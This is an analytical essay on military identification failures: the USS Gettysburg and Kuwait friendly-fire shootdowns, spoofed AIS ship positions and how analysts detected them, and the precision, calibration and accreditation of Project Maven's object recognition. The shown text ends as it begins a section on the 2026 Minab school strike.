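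The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had about a minute at most between the two launches, so that finding seems harsh if it concerns only what he could have learned in that time. The five-minute delay is harder to excuse, because the ship had a third friendly aircraft among its targets.

### Faulty system or faulty crew

The Navy's public explanation was mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF and Hawkeye faults a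 few paragraphs later. The investigation itself lists the ship's deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

There is still good evidence for the training explanation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and the crew in its operations room did not understand when the aircraft were leaving or how they would return. With a reliable list of returning aircraft, the crew would have had a reason to suspect that friendly aircraft were in the air.

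The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they found that he had "low situational awareness", which his team could not help him regain, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the ship on 30 January 2025. Some outlets say the Navy "relieved" him, but that word can also describe an ordinary handover, and *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) says he had finished his tour. The Navy has not said whether it punished him.

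The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The crew's reliance was an unusual form of automation bias because they trusted the absence of a label and acted on what the investigators called "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

The strongest evidence for the equipment explanation came from the Navy's own officers briefing reporters. One said the IFF interoperability fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting defects in Aegis. These statements support Eyer's general claim about faulty software, though not every detail of it. Eyer also had reason to sympathise with a cruiser captain, and the Navy had reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve the rest of its fleet.

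More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and the Gettysburg shootdown was the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. That suggests the software fault was not enough to cause a shootdown by itself. The other crews were not necessarily better, because they may never have had a helicopter landing, a change of shift and a wave of returning aircraft at the same moment. Business Insider notes that a German warship also fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024, and the missiles failed to reach it only because of a technical malfunction.

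If IFF had been working properly, Aegis would have blocked both shots whatever the crew believed. The IFF fault would also not have mattered if the crew had called the carrier and listened to the answer. The captain can fairly be blamed for firing without that check and for not acting on IFF problems that several of his crew had noticed, but not for failing to diagnose software defects that nobody had told him about.

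The $55 million should prevent this particular fault from recurring, and the Navy has also started 15 training initiatives. Even with both measures, the next crew might not know that a different input had failed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted partial responsibility when he signed the report. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its level of skill, and that a proper assessment would have encouraged a "questioning attitude". A display showing which inputs were working would have given the operators something specific to question.

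### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued on 2 March by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, says the jets went down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM did not say which weapon hit the jets, what the Kuwaiti crews saw on their screens or whether IFF was working, and it left the cause to an investigation.

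Commentators have gone further than CENTCOM's statement. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* asks whether the fault was in the jets' IFF or on the receiving end, which is the right question for the investigators. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) asserts that the shootdowns were "not operator error" and blames national air pictures that do not share tracks in real time. It recommends the Integrated Battle Command System, an American network that would combine data from any sensor into one picture. CENTCOM's statement does not establish that a lack of sharing caused the shootdowns, though better sharing might well have saved the three jets. Gettysburg already belonged to a network built to share friendly positions, and its crew fired because they thought that network was working.

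## False ship positions and forged inputs

Gettysburg's crew lacked friendly position reports that should have reached their screens, but reports that arrive normally can also be false. Most large ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes the ship's position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it by radio with its identity, course and speed. Other ships use the broadcasts to avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites also receive them, and commercial websites combine them into maps of world shipping. An ordinary AIS message contains nothing that proves who sent it.

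Warships often switch AIS off. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC in *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* that the military mainly used AIS to show captains the merchant ships they had to protect or track. A false AIS position is therefore most dangerous to a staff that follows shipping in waters its own radars do not cover.

### Two warships that stayed in Odesa

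Near midnight on 18 June 2021, the tracking site MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A live webcam showed that both ships were still docked in Odesa, roughly 300 km away (Bateman, 2021, *HMS Defender*).

On 29 June the ship-tracking sites MarineTraffic and VesselFinder placed the American destroyer USS Ross five miles off Crimea. A webcam again showed the ship in Odesa, according to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. The US Navy confirmed the next day that the ship had been in port since 27 June.

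Between these two incidents, on 23 June, the real Defender sailed close to Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. An officer who stopped trusting such tracks after the first fake could have dismissed a true report of the ship five days later.

### From nine ships to nearly a hundred

In February 2021, Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for two environmental groups that monitor ships, found AIS tracks showing false positions for nine Swedish warships. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* reports that he then noticed an unusual pattern in the messages, turned it into a search query and ran it on other AIS data. The query matched track segments for nearly 100 naval vessels.

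He then looked for evidence of where the ships had really been, using satellite images, published photographs and confirmation from navies. In September 2020, for example, AIS showed the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships heading for the Irish Sea. A satellite image of the area showed only water, and photographs and news articles put the ships in port elsewhere.

The BBC reports that Bergman found nearly 100 vessels with suspected false tracks from 27 August 2020 to 15 July 2021 and confirmed 15 of them, from seven countries. Two of the suspected vessels were Russian and the rest belonged to NATO members or their allies. Headlines about "over 100" faked warships round up the number of suspected cases and leave out how few he could confirm. Confirmation was difficult because clouds hid some of the positions and few people photograph the less famous ships.

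The message pattern is still good evidence about the other tracks, because Bergman could not prove that any ship with that pattern was where its track put it. The 15 confirmed cases were not a random sample, since he could confirm only ships that somebody had photographed or reported. If they had been random, we could be 95 per cent confident that at most 18 per cent of the matching tracks were genuine (0.82^15 is about 0.05). Searching for a known pattern also misses forgeries that lack it.

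Another clue was that all the false data appeared to come from receivers on shore, while satellites had the ships' true positions, according to Engadget. Analysts can also check whether a receiver could have picked up a message from the position the message gives. Global Fishing Watch, one of Bergman's employers, puts the reception range of an AIS satellite at about 1,500 nautical miles, and a shore station's range is far shorter. TWZ cites a USNI News analysis that traced the Defender positions to a station at Chornomorsk, near Odesa. That station is nearly 300 km from Sevastopol, well beyond the normal range of ship-to-shore radio. Distance alone does not prove a position false, because the humid air that bends radar beams can sometimes carry a genuine signal that far.

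Nobody has established who made the tracks. In KENW's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021), a transcript of a programme from the American broadcaster NPR, the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys recalls suspecting Russia until he saw that someone had faked the positions of Russian ships too. He could not rule out that Russia had done this to deflect suspicion. Bergman's evidence that the positions were false does not depend on who faked them.

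### Why fusion lets a plausible forgery through

The Chornomorsk station's data went to other ship-tracking services as well as MarineTraffic. A headquarters that subscribed to three of them could have received three matching tracks of Defender. If its software counted these as independent reports, it would have reduced the stated error, as it would for a radar report that arrived both directly and through a relay.

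Trackers do test for bad data. A common test measures how far a new report falls from the predicted position, compared with the error the software expects:

ratio = distance from prediction ÷ √(P + R)

The software divides the distance between a ship's reported and predicted positions by the square root of P + R, where P and R are the variances of the prediction and the report. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 30 metres and the report 10 metres, so the square root is about 32 metres, and the software rejects any report with a ratio above 3. If interference moves a ship's reported position by 60 km in a minute, the ratio is about 1,900 and the software rejects the report. If a forged destroyer moves at a steady 15 knots, its reports might fall 20 metres from the prediction. The ratio is then about 0.6, so the software accepts them.

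The test can only compare new reports in a track with earlier ones, and in a forgery the same person made both. Bergman told NPR that someone had gone to "quite a bit of effort" to make the naval tracks plausible. Once the software is following such a track, it may discard a true report from the ship in port because that report is 300 km from the predicted position.

Fusion helps more when another sensor covers the same water, but only if the software counts a lack of detections as evidence. Some systems keep a track for as long as any one source reports it. That is sensible for a ship beyond radar range, but if a working radar should detect the ship and doesn't, the display should show "AIS only, no radar detection".

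### Interference around the Strait of Hormuz

AIS can also broadcast a false position when nobody has tampered with the transponder or its messages. Jamming drowns out signals from navigation satellites, so a ship's receiver loses its position. Spoofing those signals makes the receiver calculate a wrong position, which the transponder then broadcasts under the ship's real name.

JMIC (2025), a naval information centre that warns merchant ships of threats, reported a sharp rise in satellite navigation interference in and around the Gulf between 3 and 7 October 2025. The interference affected receivers that used several satellite constellations, not just GPS. It also affected the electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios that take their position from those receivers. An officer who compares the chart with the AIS display may therefore see the same false position on both.

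The problem grew when war broke out on 28 February 2026. JMIC (2026) counted more than 600 disruption events in one day in March, affecting several hundred ships and other maritime assets. *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming* (UA.News) reports that an expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected an average of 970 vessels a day in the strait in June. In November JMIC still listed interference there, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to Harding's (2026) *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*.

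Some false positions were easy to recognise. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, reports that live maps showed hundreds of ships in near-perfect circles, a few of them on land. On 10 March the interference produced a more misleading pattern off the Emirates, where ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that MarineTraffic identified these tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and with the movements of other vessels at the same time. A ship's heading usually comes from a gyrocompass, which does not use satellites, so it can contradict a false track.

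These tracks may have been a side effect of air defence. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* notes that, besides Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been interfering with signals, which can throw off satellite-guided weapons. The consequences can be serious for the ship, and Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns that automated compliance systems can misread false tracks, for example as port calls that a ship never made.

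Interference also distorts traffic counts. JMIC counted seven cargo transits in one day in March, compared with a normal 138 vessels, but the count excluded ships that had switched AIS off. False crossings could inflate such a count, and the analytics firm Kpler said it was filtering them out.

Two counts can also differ when both are right. JMIC's November bulletin put traffic at single to low double digits a day on independent tracking data, which covered cargo ships that crossed without American help. It put traffic at about 34 a day on American data, which covered only ships the Americans had assisted. An analyst should rule out a difference in definitions before suspecting a forgery.

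### A tanker in the wrong place and a tanker with no past

The tanker Skipper shows how analysts can tell outside interference from a crew's own falsification. On 5 July 2025, its AIS position jumped into a circling pattern at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) attributes this to interference. A few hours later, the ship began broadcasting movements unrealistic for a vessel, probably because its operators were falsifying them. A European radar satellite passed over at 02:39 the next morning and detected no ship at the broadcast position.

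The empty image is strong evidence that Skipper was not at its reported position, because the ship is 333 metres long. Suppose an analyst initially gives even odds that the ship is there, and the radar would detect a ship that large 99 times in 100. After an empty image, the chance that the ship is there falls to 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1 per cent. For a small fishing boat that the radar detects only half the time, the chance falls only to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33 per cent. These detection rates are invented for illustration. An empty image also doesn't show where the ship really is, and a satellite may not pass over for days.

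gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an Iranian supertanker that may not have existed. The ship, named Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some tracking sites on 22 November 2026. By the next day its signals placed it past the American naval blockade, which would have been the first such passage since the United States reimposed the blockade in July.

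The tanker had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life. It had no recorded voyages before that Sunday, and several other tracking services did not show it at all. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist. An analyst can make all of these checks from an office. They would not have exposed the false Defender track, because Defender is a real ship with a long history. The blockading navy had a simpler check, since it had ships nearby that could look for the tanker.

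### Tests of plausibility and outside sensors

Physical tests take little computing power, and software can apply them to every ship. They check whether a track is consistent with the speed a ship can reach, the coastline, the water depth and the ship's heading. They catch many effects of interference and careless falsifications, but a well-made forgery passes. They also raise false alarms when two ships broadcast the same identity number, because a single track then seems to jump between two correct positions.

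Comparing the position with a sensor the forger does not control is a stronger check, for the reasons the missile-warning alarms showed. JMIC, for example, advised crews to check their satellite-derived position against radar ranges and visual bearings. If the chart puts a headland 5 km away and the radar measures 11 km, the ship's position on the chart is wrong. This works only within range of something whose position the crew knows. Staff ashore cannot make this comparison themselves, so they have to wait for a satellite or ask a ship or aircraft to look.

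Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that AI systems can produce synthetic satellite images of military deployments that never happened. He does not analyse any particular image. An analyst who finds a satellite image online can check it by asking the satellite's operator for the original, or by looking for another company's image of the same place on the same day.

The analyst can also measure the shadows. The length of a shadow is

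height ÷ tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

A 30-metre tower casts a 30-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees up, but only a 17-metre shadow at 60 degrees. If the caption gives a time when the sun was at 60 degrees and the shadow measures 30 metres, the time is wrong or someone has altered the picture. Correct shadows are much weaker evidence that a picture is genuine, since an edited copy of a real photograph may keep them.

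### What a signature proves

Humphreys has suggested adding a digital signature to each AIS message, according to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory (2021). The sender computes the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the holder of the secret key made the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true.

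| Case | Would a signature have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Defender off Sevastopol | Yes, if the forger did not have the ship's key |
| Straight tracks towards Hormuz | No. Each ship would have signed the false position its receiver supplied |
| Skipper | No. The operators could have signed their own false positions |
| Khat Shekan | Only if the authority issuing keys refused one to a ship that does not exist |

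The last case is difficult because national authorities would probably issue the keys, and a government could issue one for a phantom tanker. Humphreys also told NPR that securing AIS would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of radios at enormous cost. During the changeover, receivers would still have to accept unsigned messages from older ships. Signatures would be easier to introduce for satellite images, which come from far fewer suppliers, but a signed photograph can still have a wrong caption. Written claims also need a record of their sources, as the section on language models explains.

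### People on the spot

Webcams and observers in Odesa exposed the false Defender track, but Bergman found most of the suspected forgeries by searching message data, and a radar satellite revealed Skipper's false position. Krohley's claim that human observation is the only reliable way to establish the truth amid synthetic content is therefore too strong for ship positions. He wants soldiers and researchers in the field to write structured reports for the military's AI systems, chiefly about local people and politics.

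A person at the dock can check whether a ship is there, which no amount of AIS data can settle. The answer is useful only if it arrives in time and the observer has looked for the ship itself rather than consulted a tracking website. Observers can also lie or mistake one grey warship for another, and there is usually nobody to ask on the open sea. A navy can verify its own ships' positions more easily by calling them.

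Physical decoys defeat some of these defences without any false data. If an army parks a plywood missile launcher in a field, a camera correctly records its shape, size and position. A valid signature would prove that the photograph is authentic, and a second camera would confirm the shape. To find the error in the label "missile launcher", an analyst needs evidence other than shape, such as engine heat, wheel tracks or crews coming and going over several days. Even that evidence may be inconclusive, since a good decoy can imitate some of these signs and a real launcher may sit cold and unattended for a week.

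## Maven's object recognition and what an accuracy figure tells an operator

The US military now often uses software to suggest labels for objects in photographs, such as "missile launcher", before an analyst has looked at the images. The best-known software comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch.

CSIS separates two things that people call "Maven": the recognition models, which find objects in images, and the Maven Smart System, the platform that puts those objects on a map with data from other sources. Google worked on early recognition models but left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir later built the platform. The map also shows radar tracks and intercepted signals that no recognition model has processed, so an accuracy figure for the models doesn't cover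 everything on the screen.

### From a photograph to a yellow box

A recognition model learns from images in which people have marked and named each object, which is dull and expensive work. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the first volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled swear words on the imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, has since offered a labelling contract worth about $700 million.

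The model picks out areas of a new image that resemble its training examples and gives each a label and a confidence score. The Smart System draws a yellow box around each area. In the demonstration that Manson describes in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), blue boxes marked schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A camera can show a building's shape but often not its use, which has to come from records. The next section discusses a record that was out of date.

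An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the item next goes to an officer who chooses targets, then to a firing unit, and finally back to analysts, who examine the damage. Probasco reports that Army leaders want to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of about 20 people, the size she describes, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), an officer says "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the software.

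Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director in 2025, told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an automatic passport gate, while the object his agency is looking for fills about 0.02 per cent. An image holds about 5,000 patches of that size, so a model that wrongly boxed one in every 1,000 empty patches would put about five false boxes on each image.

### Where the 60 per cent comes from

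The most widely repeated accuracy figure for Maven comes from a 2024 Bloomberg broadcast. It reported that people at the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed the Smart System through its exercises, could correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Maven's rate was closer to 60 per cent, and as low as 30 per cent when there was snow or cloud or when it was looking for a new type of object.

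Bloomberg did not say how many images the test used, who chose them, or whether the people and the software saw the same ones. It also did not say how often the people or the software mistook something else for a tank. The figure probably means that Maven recognised six of every ten real tanks it was shown.

Later accounts applied the figure more broadly. *Inside Project Maven* referred to tanks, but an online summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, changed this to "objects". By 2026, Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* was giving about 60 per cent as Maven's overall targeting accuracy in the war with Iran. No official has published such a figure, and the 60 per cent is most likely the old tank figure applied to a different war.

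Manson also reported, according to Kraus's review of her book, that more than half of Maven's detections in its early deployments were wrong. That is a share of the boxes the software drew, so it cannot be compared directly with the 60 per cent, which is a share of the tanks. The early software was still of some use, because during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

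Official figures from 2025 and 2026 are about speed and volume:

- Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before the models produce their detections, had improved by 80 per cent in a year.
- In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, he reports that analysts sorted 40 per cent more imagery than before.
- He also described one targeting cell whose work went "from hours to minutes" in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025).
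- Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives usage figures for the Iran campaign and its 13,000 airstrikes.

None of these shows how often a label was right. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven is helping with accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no number and describes no test. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no error rate either. The public therefore has no accuracy figure for Maven from either year. Manson reports that the accuracy of the models for recognising Chinese ships "is not where anyone would want it to be" despite an enormous collection of images.

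The Pentagon has a decent reason to keep such accuracy figures secret, since an enemy who knew that Maven was less accurate in snow could move launchers when it snowed. That reason doesn't apply to the operators, who need the figures more than anyone.

Even if the figures of 84 and 60 per cent were still correct, the choice between people and software would also depend on how much imagery each can examine. Modern War Institute (2026) says algorithms can outperform people at identifying objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy. One commercial satellite company estimated in 2022 that an analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Suppose a staff has time to open 5 per cent of its imagery and recognises 84 per cent of the tanks there. If the tanks are spread evenly, it finds about 4 per cent of the total. Software that scans all the imagery and recognises 60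 per cent does far better, provided somebody can deal with its false alarms.

### Ten launchers among 10,000 objects

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 10 are missile launchers. A detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It produces

9 launchers + 100 other objects = 109 alerts

The detector's recall, the share of real launchers that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is about 8 per cent (9 of 109). Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent because it correctly ignores nearly all the cars and lorries, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent.

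An officer looking at a yellow box needs the precision. An officer looking at an empty stretch of map needs the recall, because he wants to know what the software could have missed. Precision depends heavily on how common the object is, even when the detector doesn't change:

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
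| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The published 60 per cent for tanks is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular box is correct. If the figure is recall and the model also flags 1 per cent of other objects as tanks, 98 per cent of tank alerts would be right in an armoured column with 500 tanks among 1,000 vehicles. Only 6 per cent would be right in a scene with 10 tanks among 10,000 objects.

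Human confirmation helps less than one might expect. Suppose an analyst checks the 109 alerts and is right 84 per cent of the time, both for launchers and for other objects. (The 84 per cent is Bloomberg's figure for a different task.) She keeps about 8 of the 9 launchers, but also about 16 of the 100 other objects, so two-thirds of the "confirmed" launchers are something else. To do better, she has to be right about the ordinary lorries far more than 84 per cent of the time, and she probably is when the image is clear and she has more than a minute.

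Engineers can also raise the confidence needed for an alert. The detector might then flag 6 launchers and only 10 other objects, which increases precision to 38 per cent but leaves four launchers unflagged instead of one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how alerts are used, since a false alarm wastes fuel if it only sends a drone to look but can kill people if it goes onto a list of targets.

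Whitworth wants several sources behind each positive identification. Suppose a second sensor confirms 90 per cent of the flagged launchers and only 5 per cent of the false alerts. About 8 launchers and 5 other objects remain, and precision rises from 8 to 62 per cent. This works only if the second sensor is independent of the first. The second sensor can't find the launcher that the first detector missed unless somebody uses it to search the whole area, not just the flagged locations.

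### When 90 per cent confidence is right 60 per cent of the time

An operator usually sees a confidence score beside a label. Testers can check the score's calibration by grouping bounding boxes with the same stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. This invented reliability table covers 1,000 boxes from desert images, the kind the model was trained on, and 1,000 from images of snow.

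| Stated confidence | Boxes | Right in desert | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 (90%) | 240 (60%) |
| 60% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 105 (35%) |
| 30% | 300 | 90 (30%) | 45 (15%) |

In the desert the model is perfectly calibrated. In snow it shows the same numbers on the screen, and they are much too high.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, sums this up in one figure:

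Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in a label and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A label with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The model averages 0.17 in the desert and 0.26 in snow. A model that put 50 per cent on every box would score 0.25, so in snow an operator would do slightly better to ignore the confidence figures and treat every label as equally likely to be right or wrong.

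Engineers can easily close part of the gap by relabelling the three groups as 60, 35 and 15 per cent, which improves the snow score to 0.20. The rest remains because the model has become worse at distinguishing tanks from other things, and only better images or retraining can fix that.

The Brier score has the same weakness as overall accuracy when the objects being sought are rare. A model that gave a zero chance of being a launcher to each of the 10,000 objects above would score 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, so testers should also report the score for the launchers alone.

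Calibration fails in new conditions because a confidence score reflects what similar-looking patterns turned out to be in the training images. Manson gives several examples. In the Philippines, the background was green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, the models failed in snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. On drone boats with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens was enough to disrupt tracking. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she also mentions "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use. A model with fixed settings loses accuracy because the images it receives come to differ from the ones it learned from, not because of use itself.

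In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating confidence on increasingly distorted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Every method got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones.

Calibration can also fail when the images are as clear as before but the mix of objects in them changes. Suppose that 90 per cent of the boxes marked "launcher, 90%" really are launchers and the rest are lorries that resemble them, a ratio of nine to one. If the enemy then withdraws nine in ten of the launchers and leaves the lorries, the ratio falls to 0.9 to one, and only 47 per cent of the boxes with that label are right.

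### Noticing the change

Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. That is useful, but someone must have enough correct answers to compare with the software's.

Statistical tests can warn of a change in conditions without needing correct answers. They compare new images, or the model's output on them, with a reference set from the conditions in which the model was tested. Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019), and one of the best checked only whether the distribution of a trained model's outputs had changed. A headquarters could run this test continuously with few resources.

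The test can detect a change, but not whether the labels have become worse. If the share of objects flagged as launchers rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the enemy may have brought up launchers or the model may be misreading snow-covered lorries. A drop is even harder to interpret, because the map looks the same whether the model has stopped recognising tanks or the enemy has withdrawn them.

To tell these apart, analysts have to check a sample. If they examine 100 randomly chosen boxes and find 40 right, the true precision is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, which is precise enough to show that a stated 90 is wrong. Estimating recall is harder. In the example above, one launcher is among nearly 9,900 unflagged objects, and a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss it. A staff can instead photograph vehicles whose positions it already knows, including its own, and count how many the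 model finds. Results for its own vehicles may not match those for the enemy's, but if the model misses most of them in the snow, operators know it may miss enemy vehicles there too.

Retraining can work once a staff knows that a model is failing. After the early failures in Ukraine, the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies retrained their models. Scores that had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent began to recover. Manson says that this took time, and a staff is least able to wait in the opening days of a war. Tanks queued on a road are also unusually easy to photograph, and a model that learned from them might still miss tanks under trees.

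### Several labels instead of one

A model can show uncertainty by listing several possible labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, produces such lists with a mathematical guarantee, for example that they will include the true label 90 per cent of the time. It works with almost any recognition model.

Engineers first set aside some labelled images that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them. For each, they compute

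score = 1 − the confidence the model gave to the true label

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If it is 0.75, the software lists every label for a new image that scores 0.75 or less, which means a confidence of at least 25 per cent. If the model gives an object 55 per cent for launcher, 30 for fuel lorry and 15 for bus, the operator sees "launcher or fuel lorry", which is less satisfying than "launcher, 55%" but shows her what she has to rule out.

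The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new image in with the 99 old ones, no one could tell which was new. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90. If the 99 old images show desert and the new one shows snow, the new one is easy to pick out and the guarantee no longer holds, but the software still produces lists and the display can still show the 90 per cent figure.

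Researchers have found partial repairs. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that engineers can give more weight to old images that resemble the new ones. This requires that a given appearance still means the same thing, so it fails against a new decoy, and it needs at least some old images with snow in them. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the method after every answer:

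new error allowance = old allowance + γ × (target error rate − latest error)

The latest error is 1 if the true label was missing from the list and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and γ (gamma) set to 0.05, a miss cuts the allowance by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the lists longer, and a correct list raises it by half a point. Over a long run the error rate settles near the target whatever changes. But each update requires the true label, which in a war may arrive weeks later or never. If a strike destroys the object, the wreckage may not show what it was.

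A 90 per cent guarantee across all objects may also not hold for a rare class. Across 10,000 objects it allows 1,000 mistakes, which could include all 10 launchers. Engineers can restore the guarantee for launchers by calculating a separate threshold for them, but they need enough labelled images of launchers from the same conditions. For a new enemy weapon they may have only two or three photographs, which is too few to set a threshold this way.

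### What accreditation covers

In 2024, NGA launched AGAIM (Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models; GEOINT is geospatial intelligence), a pilot scheme for accrediting recognition models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the pilot aimed to set a government standard for judging robustness and reliability. By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that an accredited model counts as vetted for operational use, which could help its maker win contracts.

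NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. An operator might wrongly take "accredited" to mean that the model works where she is. A careful company could deserve accreditation even if its model, trained on desert imagery, failed in the Philippines.

There is a good argument for judging the procedure. In Ukraine, companies retrained models overnight, so an accreditation tied to one version would not have covered the model in use the next morning. If the accredited procedure includes retraining and a quick test on local images, the new version can go into service with some assurance. That assurance depends on the test, which requires someone to have local images with known answers before the fighting starts.

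The Army can check some of Maven's output against known answers in Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps's exercise series. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed the software and soldiers tested it, in some exercises by firing live rounds at practice targets. The organisers know where those targets are, so they can measure recall, which is nearly impossible in combat. But practice targets tend to be far more common on a range than launchers are in a real country, so precision will be higher in an exercise than in a war.

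American allies have mostly set rules for AI in general rather than for recognition models. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, covers the development, testing and use of AI throughout a system's life. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023. NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, and its members now need accuracy figures for their own terrain, because good results in the Gulf don't show how well a model will work in a Norwegian winter.

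Users also need training. NGA is setting up a course on assessing AI risks for both developers and users, and in early 2026 the U.S. Army was preparing an eight-hour practical course for Maven operators. Eight hours is enough time to teach the controls and show each unit a reliability table for the area where it will deploy, if such a table exists.

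## The Minab school strike of 2026 and an out-of-date record

The records Maven uses to identify a building's function can be years out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. American databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which had a base next door.

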